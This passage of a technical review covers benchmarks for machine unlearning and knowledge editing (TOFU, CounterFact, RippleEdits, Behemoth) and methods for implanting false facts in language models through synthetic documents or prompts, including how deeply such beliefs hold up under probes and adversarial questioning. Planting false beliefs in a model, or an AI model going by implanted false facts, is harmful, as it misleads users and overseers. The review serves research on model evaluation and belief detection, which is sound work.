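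The combined score can rank another method above the retain model, which is perfect by definition. The retain model gets only 0.58 because it guesses some answers, which lowers its forgetting score. A method with SimNPO's privacy and utility scores and a forgetting score of 0.63 would get 0.72. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that combining the scores differently can produce a very different ranking.

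The choice of forget set seems to matter less to how methods rank. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that methods broadly keep their ranks across the three sets, and uses only the 5% and 10% sets because they are harder. It scores forgetting with a harmonic mean of four of the measures that Dorna and colleagues found most reliable, and also uses a language model as a judge. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) examines all 398 unlearned models that the OpenUnlearning project has released, then retrains some of them to study how forgotten facts come back. Two years after its release, TOFU remains a standard test, but few researchers would now accept its original p-value as sufficient evidence.

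A method's score may also depend on the model it starts from. In *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) applied the same methods to copies of models saved before and after "grokking", when a model gets better at handling new examples long after it has fitted its training data. In image models and in a language model on a TOFU-like task, the later copies lost the target data with less damage to performance on the rest. Most TOFU results start from a model that has made only a few passes over the data, so they cover one stage of learning.

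### Asking two questions at once

The main critique of TOFU is that each of its questions is about either a forgotten author or a retained one, while real users' questions can involve both. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked at 72 papers on unlearning from 2024 and found that 82% used separate forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, appeared in 31% of the papers.

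Thaker and colleagues made a very small change to the test by joining questions about forgotten authors to questions about retained ones, which gave 400 pairs for the largest forget set. In one pair, the model must name the author born in Astana on February 7, 1952, and the author born in Accra on July 17, 1953. The answers are Nikolai Abilov, whom the model should have forgotten, and Adwoa Ampomah, whom it should remember.

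As one would hope, the retain model made up a vague answer about the first author and named Ampomah. A model unlearned by preference optimization replied, "I'm not sure I can help with that", withholding an answer it gave when asked about Ampomah alone. ECO, a newer method that uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten material, classified the pair as harmless. The model then named both authors, including the one it was supposed to have forgotten.

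Across all the pairs, models using preference optimization or ECO answered questions about the retained authors much worse than when the same questions were asked alone. In most failures, the models treated the entire request as forbidden. Gradient ascent's answers declined very little, although they were worse to begin with. Ranking the methods on separate questions would not have shown this advantage.

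The experiment shows that some methods teach a model to recognize a type of request instead of removing a fact. The test is fair because the requests are in plain English and contain no trick, and the retain model's example shows that a model can handle them. But the experiment covers only three methods, and Thaker and colleagues trained with two of them for a single pass, so it can't show how common the failure is.

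### Fitting a method to the test

Thaker and colleagues also "solved" TOFU without any unlearning. GPT-4 followed an instruction to use each author's full name when it wrote the dataset, so nearly every question or answer contains one. The researchers' filter searches the question and the model's reply for the names of authors the model is supposed to forget, and if it finds one, it replaces the reply with "I'm sorry, I can't answer that."

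| Forget set | Forgotten questions refused | Retained questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 100% |

The filter failed only on a question and answer that gave just an author's last name. It also leaves questions about real authors and world facts untouched, since they never mention a TOFU author. Outside the benchmark, it would fail if someone described the person to be forgotten without naming them, or if another person had the same name.

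This result is less damaging to TOFU's own scoring than it seems. Thaker and colleagues counted refusals and correct answers, whereas forget quality requires a model to behave like the retain model, which makes up an answer instead of refusing. They concede that a fixed refusal does not meet this standard, but the filter's score is undefined rather than low. The filter gives any answer that contains the author's name a probability of zero, whether the answer is right or wrong, so the truth ratio is zero divided by zero.

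The broader objection is that TOFU tests an unlearning method on the same questions it trained on, with only the answers paraphrased. Thaker and colleagues found a more serious case on WMDP, where ECO's classifier had learned from the test questions themselves. The testing software put a line naming the subject before each question, and the classifier had learned to rely on the word "college", which often appeared in the names of harmless subjects. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing between two classes.

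Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include held-out questions in formats that developers have not seen, and that researchers state what kind of user or attacker a method should withstand. They also suggest concentrating on knowledge added in fine-tuning, such as the invented facts in TOFU, because it allows comparison with a retrained model.

### The repaired benchmarks

Much of the same team turned the critique into a benchmark, *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), which combines questions about material to be forgotten with questions about material to be retained. It covers TOFU and three datasets about real things, including the Harry Potter books and 200 famous people. The main results are for the real-world datasets. After gradient ascent, the overlap between a model's answers to questions about retained material and the original model's answers fell from 0.31 to 0.14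 when a Harry Potter question came first. It fell from 0.25 to 0.09 when the questions were paired with one about a famous person. Overlap fell similarly with other methods, and simple methods often matched or beat newer ones.

Some of that drop may come from asking two questions instead of one. Hu and colleagues do not report how much the original model's answers change when it gets the same pairs. In one of their examples, the original model explains Euler's theorem quite differently after a question about a virus than when asked about the theorem alone. That change would lower a word-overlap score even though no unlearning had taken place. The retain model could provide the missing control for TOFU, but the real datasets have no such model.

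*BLUR* also tests whether harmless further training brings back forgotten knowledge, using texts that are closely, loosely or not at all related to it. TOFU's authors are wholly fictitious and cut off from other knowledge, which makes them easy to control but also makes it hard to say which other texts are closely related to them and which only loosely. Hu and colleagues therefore left TOFU out of this test.

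The repairs also don't settle how an unlearned model should behave. If it matches the retain model, it will invent a birthplace or a genre for a forgotten author, which a user may believe. If it says that it doesn't know, it departs from the retain model, and Hu and colleagues point out that the refusal may reveal that somebody asked for the information to be removed. A model scores higher on TOFU's forget quality when it invents answers as the retain model does, though many developers would probably prefer it to say that it doesn't know.

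The problem with mixed questions persists in recent methods. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured it on WMDP in *RA²* by placing a question from the forgotten field before an unrelated multiple-choice question. With RMU, accuracy on the unrelated questions fell from 56.4% to 29.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Their method moves the model's representations of forgotten material toward those of nearby harmless text instead of in an arbitrary direction. With it, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 43.0%, about half the drop seen with RMU.

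Hwang and colleagues extended the test to languages not used in unlearning. In *μ²-Bench*, they train a model on facts about 200 invented people in four languages, make it forget up to 5% of them in the same four, and then ask about them in four others. In one setting, the model learns and unlearns in English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans, and the extra questions are in Spanish, Latvian, Chinese and Urdu. As in TOFU, the reference is a model that was never trained on the forgotten people. Hwang and colleagues also leave another 50 invented people out of training to check whether the model is still more familiar with a forgotten person than with one it never learned about.

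Hwang and colleagues compared LingTea, an unlearning method designed for several languages, with three general methods. They adjusted all four to preserve about the same amount of retained knowledge. LingTea reduced the probability of the forgotten answers most in 8 of 12 comparisons in the languages used for unlearning, and in 10 of 12 in other languages. Methods that look similar on the questions they trained on can therefore differ more on the same facts in another language. TOFU would not reveal this difference because its questions are in English.

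## How do invented facts test knowledge editing?

Knowledge editing replaces a fact, whereas unlearning removes it. The tasks are similar enough that *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used editing methods to unlearn facts by making a refusal the new answer. But an unlearning experiment with invented facts can use a retain model as its target. The equivalent target for an edit would be a model trained on text from a world where the new fact is true, and researchers would first have to decide what else is different in that world. Most avoid this question by testing only the edited fact and closely related ones.

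### Three scores for an edit

In the usual test, researchers edit a model to give a real subject a false property. A true fact would be less useful, because the model may have preferred the correct answer before the edit. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues therefore filled the CounterFact dataset with false answers that a model would normally rate as less likely than the true ones. If the model prefers such an answer after the edit, the edit is almost certainly the cause.

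One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. After the edit, researchers compare the probabilities of the two cities in three kinds of sentence:

- The efficacy score is the share of edited sentences for which the new answer is more probable than the old one.
- The paraphrase score is the same share for other wordings of the edited sentence.
- The neighbourhood score is the share of sentences about neighbours, here other organizations based in Ankara, for which the old answer is still more probable.

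The prompts below come from the record, but the probabilities are made up.

| Prompt | Kind | Ankara | Glasgow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The headquarters of Gazi University is in | Edited sentence | 0.02 | 0.90 | Pass |
| The headquarter of Gazi University is located in | Paraphrase | 0.10 | 0.45 | Pass |
| Gazi University is headquartered in | Paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.12 | Fail |
| AnadoluJet's headquarters are in | Neighbour | 0.25 | 0.04 | Pass |
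| The headquarter of Turkish Red Crescent is located in | Neighbour | 0.08 | 0.15 | Fail |

If seven of the record's ten neighbour prompts pass, the scores for this edit are 1, 0.5 and 0.7. Meng and colleagues average each score over all edits, then take the harmonic mean of the three averages. With these scores as the averages, the result would be 3 ÷ (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.7) = 0.68.

They built the dataset to test their own method, ROME (rank-one model editing). To find where a model recalls a fact, they had blurred the subject's name with noise and then restored the model's internal values piece by piece, to see which ones brought back the right answer. The decisive values were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. ROME treats a weight matrix W in one of these layers as a memory that turns a key k, which represents the subject, into a value v, which carries its properties.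 It finds a value v\* that makes the model answer "Glasgow", then changes W so that the university's key k\* produces v\*. The same change shifts the output for any other key k by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (C⁻¹k\* · k) ÷ (C⁻¹k\* · k\*)

where C is a matrix estimated from the keys of ordinary Wikipedia text. For Gazi University the fraction is 1, so the edit takes full effect. For a subject whose key has no overlap with k\* in this sense, it is 0. Meng and colleagues chose neighbours that share the old property because they expected their keys to be similar, which would make them the likeliest victims.

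The table shows percentages for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. Constrained fine-tuning limits how much each weight can change, and MEND uses a second network trained to predict suitable weight changes.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
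| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

The methods score about the same on efficacy but differ on the other two scores. Most either learned little more than the sentence or gave the new answer for the neighbours too. An older test, zsRE, checks for damage with randomly chosen facts instead of neighbours. On those facts, GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% before editing and 23.2% after fine-tuning, so zsRE showed almost no damage from a method that roughly halved the neighbourhood score.

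CounterFact is still a standard test. *FisherEdit* (2026), which presents a newer editing method, uses 975 of its edits.

### What a high score can hide

All three scores compare only two answers. The prompt about the Turkish Red Crescent passes if Ankara is more probable than Glasgow, even if the model would write "Istanbul". The margins can also be small. MEND passed 65.4% of the paraphrases, but on average the new answer was only 12 percentage points more probable than the old one.

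Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, required the model to produce the new answer exactly, and added questions that depend on the meaning of the edited sentence. One CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They made such edits to Llama-3-8B, then had it complete both the original sentences and their negations, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". With nine recent editing methods, the model gave the new answer for 96% to 98% of the original sentences and 67% to 77% of the negated ones. When they instead inserted negated statements, such as that her mother tongue is *not* English, and then asked what it is, the model gave the rejected answer in 76% to 86% of cases.

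Liu and colleagues conclude that editing creates a shortcut from the subject's name to the new answer, so the words in between have little effect. The strength of this effect depends heavily on the data. On another dataset, Wiki-Counterfact, the model gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of the negated sentences, but the edits also succeeded less often there. A model may also handle "is not" badly before any edit, which would explain some of the errors.

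In their other check, which avoids negation, they asked an edited Qwen model with 7 billion parameters whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. With MEMIT, an extension of ROME to many edits at once, the model produced 93.4% of the new answers but accepted only 37.3% of the statements as true, and no other method did better. In contrast, models that Davidson and colleagues had fine-tuned on varied sentences about invented facts could recognize a fact before they could produce it. Producing the new answer is therefore weak evidence that an edited model treats the fact as true.

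A high CounterFact score may also overstate how well a method would correct real mistakes. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that nearly all editing tests turn true answers into false ones, and that earlier work found this easier than correcting a model's errors. They also object to some of the facts in CounterFact, which gives "actor" as Tom Hanks's profession though he has several others.

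### What else should change?

If Gazi University moved to Glasgow, its students would presumably live in Scotland, but it's unclear whether it would still be a Turkish university or whether it would teach in English. CounterFact doesn't include answers to such questions, and for many false claims there may be none. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so nobody can say what probability an edited model should give to Obama being American. A claim such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes without a source or explanation, so it could mean that someone moved the tower or that it was always there. Synthetic document finetuning supplies some of this context by training the model on many documents written as if the claim were true.

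In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) focused on consequences that follow from simple rules. Their RippleEdits benchmark contains both recent real facts and false ones. One edit gives the musician Prince a sibling called Nicholas Carminowe, and the benchmark tests the edit with six kinds of question.

| Test | Example | Expected answer |
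|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Composition, onward from the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Composition, starting from another subject | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's other sibling? | Tyka Nelson |
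| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

Even here, the rules don't fully determine which other facts should change after an edit. If the edit makes Carminowe Prince's sibling, Carminowe's mother may have to change, Prince's may have to change, or the two may share only a father. Cohen and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it leaves Prince's mother unchanged.

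The researchers tested three methods that change a model's weights, including ROME and MEMIT, and counted only edits that had worked and questions whose underlying facts the model already knew. Average accuracy over the six tests was between 38% and 66%. Models nearly always recognized an alias, but often failed to draw conclusions. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, answered 53.8% of the logical questions correctly after ROME made false edits to randomly chosen subjects, but only 5.5% after false edits to popular ones. Popular subjects have more connections, so editing one has more consequences.

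The same models did much better when they read the new fact in the prompt, so unclear consequences can't explain most of these failures. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began each question with "Imagine that", followed by the edit. On average, this scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. A model can therefore work out many consequences of a fact it reads that it misses when the same fact is inserted into its weights. Some of the remaining errors may be sensible caution. In a sample of 100 logical questions, GPT-3 declined to answer 49% of the time, which the benchmark counts as failure.

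Later methods have not solved the problem. In *SUIT*'s (2025) test of 100 edits to popular subjects, three methods newer than ROME failed every composition question that started from another subject. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured wanted and unwanted changes separately. Averaged over five methods on GPT-J, the edits correctly updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but damaged 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The damage was greater where the facts to be kept had similar internal representations. Huang and colleagues did not manipulate that similarity, but the pattern fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that new places with more familiar-looking names do more damage to real facts.

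To know exactly what should follow from an edit, Hase and colleagues built a world with fixed rules. They took names and relations from Wikidata and made some properties depend on others, so that a person's school makes certain occupations more likely. They then trained a model with 83 million parameters from scratch on 204 million tokens of sentences about this world. The right probabilities after an edit follow from

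P(occupation) = sum over all schools of P(occupation | school) × P(school)

Suppose that 60% of people from one school become politicians, and 10% of people from another do. If a person almost certainly attended the second school, the probability that she is a politician is about 10%. After an edit that makes it 95% likely that she attended the first school, that probability should rise to 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 57.5%.

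Hase and colleagues edited the model with a very restricted form of fine-tuning. Some edits should also have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question. After those edits, the model always gave the new answer to the edited question, but it answered the dependent question correctly only 1% of the time. The model's answers about other people barely changed. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better, since this one was small and had not learned what words like "and" and "not" mean.

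### Behemoth

Iofinova and Alistarh built *Behemoth*, a dataset that replaces all natural language with number codes in a private vocabulary. In its main version, each of 120,000 subjects has six relations, and each relation has one of 400 values, drawn at random. They shuffled all the sentences so that the model could not use one fact about a subject as a cue for the next.

They trained a model with 31 million parameters from scratch on these sentences. After 460 passes, which took about a day on one graphics processor, it gave the right value for 95.38% of the facts. They had chosen the number of subjects to bring the model close to its capacity, though training for 1,000 passes raised accuracy to 98%.

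Iofinova and Alistarh then edited the model with ROME, ordinary fine-tuning and low-rank fine-tuning. Low-rank fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thinner matrices. For a 256 by 256 matrix, an unrestricted update has 65,536 adjustable numbers, while a rank-32 update has 2 × 256 × 32 = 16,384. To protect the other facts during fine-tuning, they mixed 250 copies of each edited fact with about 125 facts that had the same old value and 500 random facts.

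| Edit | Rank of the update | Accuracy on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 32, the lowest tested, was enough | Stayed high |
| Ten facts with the same value, all given the same new value | 32 was enough | Stayed high |
| Ten facts with different values, each given a different new value | At least 64 | Fell as the rank rose |
| A whole relation, with every value replaced by the same one | 128 or unrestricted worked best | Fell to between 70% and 80% |

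ROME, which they used only for single facts, failed about 5% of the time.

The edit to a whole relation was meant to simulate forgetting a concept. Training on 5% of the relation's facts was enough to change nearly all of them, but it badly damaged the other relations. This surprised Iofinova and Alistarh, since the model could have kept all its facts and learned to give one fixed answer to any question about that relation. The training mix contained only about 6,000 of the 600,000 facts about other relations, which may have been too few to protect the rest.

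Restricting an update to part of the network often helped. Fine-tuning either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers in just one of the model's six blocks was enough to change one fact, and accuracy on the other facts was generally better when fewer blocks changed. With ten facts the pattern reversed, and including the last block or the feed-forward layers of the first did most to preserve accuracy. Iofinova and Alistarh also tried using the tracing technique behind ROME to choose which layers to edit. It identified the layers that worked best for ROME, but not the late layers that worked best for fine-tuning.

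Two further versions of the dataset link facts. In one, relations 1 and 2 have only two possible values and always match, so either reveals the other. When ROME changed relation 1 for a subject, the edit always worked, but relation 2 changed to match only 90% of the time. When Iofinova and Alistarh made the model forget relation 1, low-rank updates mostly erased relation 2 as well. Unrestricted fine-tuning left relation 2 almost intact, so anyone could have inferred the forgotten values by asking about it.

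The other version has chains of facts, like "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". The model trained on all three kinds of statement. When an edit changed Mary's employer, her town should have changed too, but it almost never did. The model had probably memorized each person's town separately instead of deriving it from the employer. The links between employers and towns contain only about 41,000 bits, but with them added, the model could learn only about 80,000 subjects instead of 120,000. Training for five times as long on 120,000 subjects did not close the gap.

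Iofinova and Alistarh acknowledge that such simple grammar and data lack important attributes of natural language. But the simplicity gives them a complete list of the facts the model should know, so they can measure damage directly instead of inferring it from ten neighbours. They also decide what should follow from each edit, which CounterFact does not specify.

The result for chains of facts is the one most likely to depend on the simplification. In RippleEdits, GPT-2 XL, which has about 50 times as many parameters as the *Behemoth* model, answered roughly 38% of the composition questions correctly after editing with ROME, and accuracy generally rose with model size. A larger model trained on ordinary text may have learned to use links that the *Behemoth* model never learned to use. The result for matching relations is harder to attribute to the simplification, because the *Behemoth* model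 had clearly learned the connection between them. An edit to one relation usually changed the other, but unrestricted fine-tuning could erase one and leave its exact duplicate in place.

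## Does a model hold an implanted fact as it holds a real one?

After most edits, a model gives the new answer to a direct question but often fails to use it elsewhere. Knowledge from pretraining is more flexible. A model that has learned that cakes bake at 350°F can use the figure to write a recipe, program an oven or correct a user who has it wrong. If models could never use invented facts more flexibly than edited ones, experiments with invented facts would reveal little about real knowledge, however good the controls.

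### Implanting a fact with synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning imitates the way a model meets a real fact, in many different texts that take it for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant false facts in a Llama chat model with 70 billion parameters. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They implanted each fact in four steps:

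1. They started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, including background, reasons and consequences.
2. A language model listed types of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then proposed specific documents of each type, wrote them, and revised its drafts.
3. The researchers put the same short marker in front of all 40,000 documents and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
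4. They trained the model to predict this text token by token, as in pretraining, but did not train it to predict the marker.

The documents average about 500 tokens, so each fact takes about 20 million tokens of invented text. TOFU, by comparison, has 20 question-answer pairs per author. The description of the world also specifies consequences that a CounterFact-style edit leaves open. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the description could specify whether a year on Earth would still be the same length.

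Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 facts, one at a time, and sorted them into four grades of plausibility. The grades depend partly on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends.

| Grade | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of the event, but no basic knowledge |
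| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

### Testing the depth of a belief

Slocum and colleagues define "belief depth" as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. They compared synthetic documents with two methods that take fewer resources. The first was a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, that presented the fact as true. They had Claude write 20 of these prompts and used the most convincing one. The second was AlphaEdit, a recent relative of ROME, for which they split the description of the invented world into single-sentence edits.

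They first tested whether the model applied the fact without being asked about it. For the cake fact, they had it write code for a smart oven and explain the safety rules in a commercial bakery. In another test, which Slocum and colleagues describe in a summary of the work, the model estimated a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one better. Models given the fact through prompting or synthetic documents passed most of these tests, except on egregious facts in practical tasks such as coding. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed.

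A model that passes may not have worked out the consequence itself. The invented world came with consequences, so some of the 40,000 documents may have stated the answer. When Slocum and colleagues made the documents more varied without changing their number, answers to direct questions hardly changed, but results on the indirect tests improved greatly. They conclude that variety integrates the fact into the model's wider knowledge. But more varied documents probably also spell out more consequences, which would improve the indirect results too. Even then, the implanted fact would resemble a real one, because real texts also spell out consequences.

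To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Under this pressure, the prompted model often gave up the fact. The model trained on documents usually kept it, and often cited details of the invented world to defend it. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, switched between the false and the true version in at most 10% of its reasoning texts.

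Egregious facts were less robust. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A researcher who tested the model only on physics problems would have missed this.

The last group of tests examined the model's internal values with probes, simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones. A probe trained on general knowledge classified most implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the researchers had done the implanting with a prompt or with documents. Egregious facts were again the exception.

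For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added them to the probe's training data, always leaving out the fact being tested. This probe could use any difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. It detected most of the false facts implanted with documents, but missed every event after the cutoff and three of the five before it. By this measure, only plausible events became indistinguishable from real knowledge. However, the model may still accept a fact that the probe detected. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up on that.

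Plausibility also predicted success on the other tests. For most of them, the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts. Results for events after the cutoff need care, because the original model already favoured many of the false versions. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and a model that has no information about such an event will tend to answer that it didn't happen. Some of the apparent belief is therefore guessing, which also inflates scores on other invented facts.

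Synthetic documents can evidently teach a model a plausible fact even if the model could recognize them as fake. Labeling each document as synthetic and meant to make models believe something false reduced acceptance of the egregious facts but hardly affected the others. It also made no difference whether the people and institutions in the documents were real and respected, fictional or absent.

### Using a fact and only repeating it

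Other researchers have found that implanted facts affect behaviour less. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's attitude on directly related questions, but not its behaviour on practical tasks or its answers to loosely related questions. Those documents conveyed opinions as well as facts, and opinions may be harder to transfer.

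Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe a similar problem from their work at Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. Their models could state an implanted fact when asked but often did not use it in the tests it was supposed to influence. Writing documents closer to the task helped. For instance, a general statement about what European regulators prefer might not affect how a model rewrites TypeScript code, but a document about what European rules require in TypeScript code might. Success with such documents is weaker evidence of general knowledge, because the researchers have supplied the connection they want the model to make.

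Researchers also disagree about whether these tests measure belief at all. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is playing the role of a believer. Slocum and colleagues tried to separate the two by training a model on conversations in which an instruction identified the claims as false and told the model to pretend they were true. Without the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. Models trained on the ordinary documents did give them, so they had not learned only to pretend when instructed, though they could still have learned to play a role without being instructed.

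Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) write in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt alone can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, and that fine-tuning a model does not make its beliefs easier to identify. This difficulty matters when an implanted fact is supposed to replace a true one, because a model that only acts as if the implanted fact were true still retains the true one. It matters less for a study of memorization, which only measures what a model can reproduce or use.

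### Facts placed in the prompt

Prompts usually implant facts less deeply than training on documents does, but they take much less compute. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to get the benefits of both by training one model to accept any fact that appears in a certain place in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 fields, from astronomy to video games, and wrote documents in which each one was treated as true. In training, every document followed a prompt that stated its fact. They then put new false facts in the same place in the prompt and tested whether the model acted on them.

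The original 8-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with a new false fact in 9% of its answers to simple questions. That share rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model often revealed that it was following the prompt, with phrases like "the provided facts state". Sutradhar and Roger therefore added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning its source. When a user objected twice to a false fact, the original model still upheld it in 0.6% of conversations, the model trained on documents in 47%, and the model with added reinforcement learning in 55%. Models trained separately on documents about each fact resisted objections better.

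The extra training makes the results harder to interpret, because a model can learn to stop mentioning the prompt without accepting the fact any more deeply. Model size may also be a problem. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on documents and without the extra reward, acted on about 90% of the new facts, but in at most 20% of cases it did so without citing the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal values into the words they make more likely, to get evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. They counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" among the ten most likely at each of several middle layers, just after the model had read a fact. In the original model, the average count was 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. In a model trained on documents about one false fact, the average was 0.006 for that fact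 and 0.324 for other false facts. The trained model had therefore stopped representing the implanted fact as false, and had partly stopped representing other false facts that way.

That last number suggests a side effect, and a separate test found a clearer one. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional. Some were real, such as the mineral olivine, and others were names invented for the test, such as the mineral "orrenite". They calculated

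reality separation = (average probability of "real" for real things) − (average probability of "real" for fictional things)

A perfect score is 1, and a model that treats both groups alike scores 0.

| Model | "Real", for real things | "Real", for invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
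| Trained to accept facts in the prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

Training on documents about a single false fact made the models far more likely to label an unfamiliar name as real. They still classified most well-known fiction, such as Hogwarts, as fiction, with a separation of 0.925, and still classified real things as real with confidence. The effect was mostly limited to unfamiliar names, which are what invented-fact experiments use. So if researchers implant one set of facts and use another set of invented people as a control, the model's answers about the control group may change too. Comparing the model with one trained on unrelated false facts could reveal the cause, which a comparison with the untrained model would miss.

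### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Implanting a fact can also change how a model processes text that has nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed this by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts and recorded the internal values, or activations, in the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each of the five positions, they calculated

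trace = average over all texts of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

If fine-tuning affected only how the model handles questions about cakes, the trace on random text should contain nothing about cakes. To find out what the trace contained, Minder and colleagues inserted it into a prompt in which the model repeats words and looked at which words the model produced. They also added the trace to the model's activations as it wrote, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed.

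The researchers examined 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty of them, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, had each learned one of five false facts from synthetic documents. For a small Gemma model trained on the false cake facts, the most likely word was "Culinary", with a probability of 52%. When the researchers added the trace and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began a text titled "Science in a Glass" about a method of baking cakes.

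Minder and colleagues then gave these readings to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and had it work out what each model had been trained for. Across all the kinds of fine-tuning they tested, it identified the general purpose more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times as well. Its report on the cake model mentioned technical cooking instruction and thermal techniques, and scored 3 out of 5. In that case, the trace revealed the subject of the training more clearly than it revealed the false fact.

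The likely cause is that the fine-tuning documents are all about one subject. If all the training text is about cakes, a model can reduce its prediction error by predicting cake-related text from the first token, whatever the input. Minder and colleagues tested this by removing the trace from the activations. The model then predicted the cake documents worse and unrelated text better. Pretraining text covers many subjects, so a fact learned there should leave no comparable trace.

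If this explanation is right, adding ordinary text to the training mix should weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated text removed most of it, though in some cases the model then learned the intended facts less well. Slocum and colleagues had similar results. Cutting the number of synthetic documents from 40,000 to 8,000 greatly reduced how often the model brought up the implanted subject, but also how firmly it accepted the fact. Mixing in an equal amount of web text and starting each document with the marker reduced acceptance less. Training with the marker tied the subject to marked documents, which made the model less likely to bring it up elsewhere.

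Even with these precautions, models mentioned the implanted subject somewhat more often than before. Without them, the extra mentions could be conspicuous. For example, after learning false claims about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, one model mentioned the drug when advising on a career in health policy.

Some researchers want this effect. Højmark and Scheurer dropped the marker, and in some experiments the web text, because their models otherwise failed to act on the facts. An experimenter may therefore have to choose between a fact that the model rarely applies and one that it applies too readily. A model can usually answer correctly about a real fact without raising the subject unprompted. Højmark and Scheurer also found that training on synthetic documents lowered scores on general tests, and that gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, trailed off into gibberish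 in 2% to 10% of its responses.

### Joining two facts

Real knowledge is also useful because a model can combine one fact with another. *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested this with chains of two invented facts. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. A model that has learned both facts should be able to answer where Russ's spouse was born.

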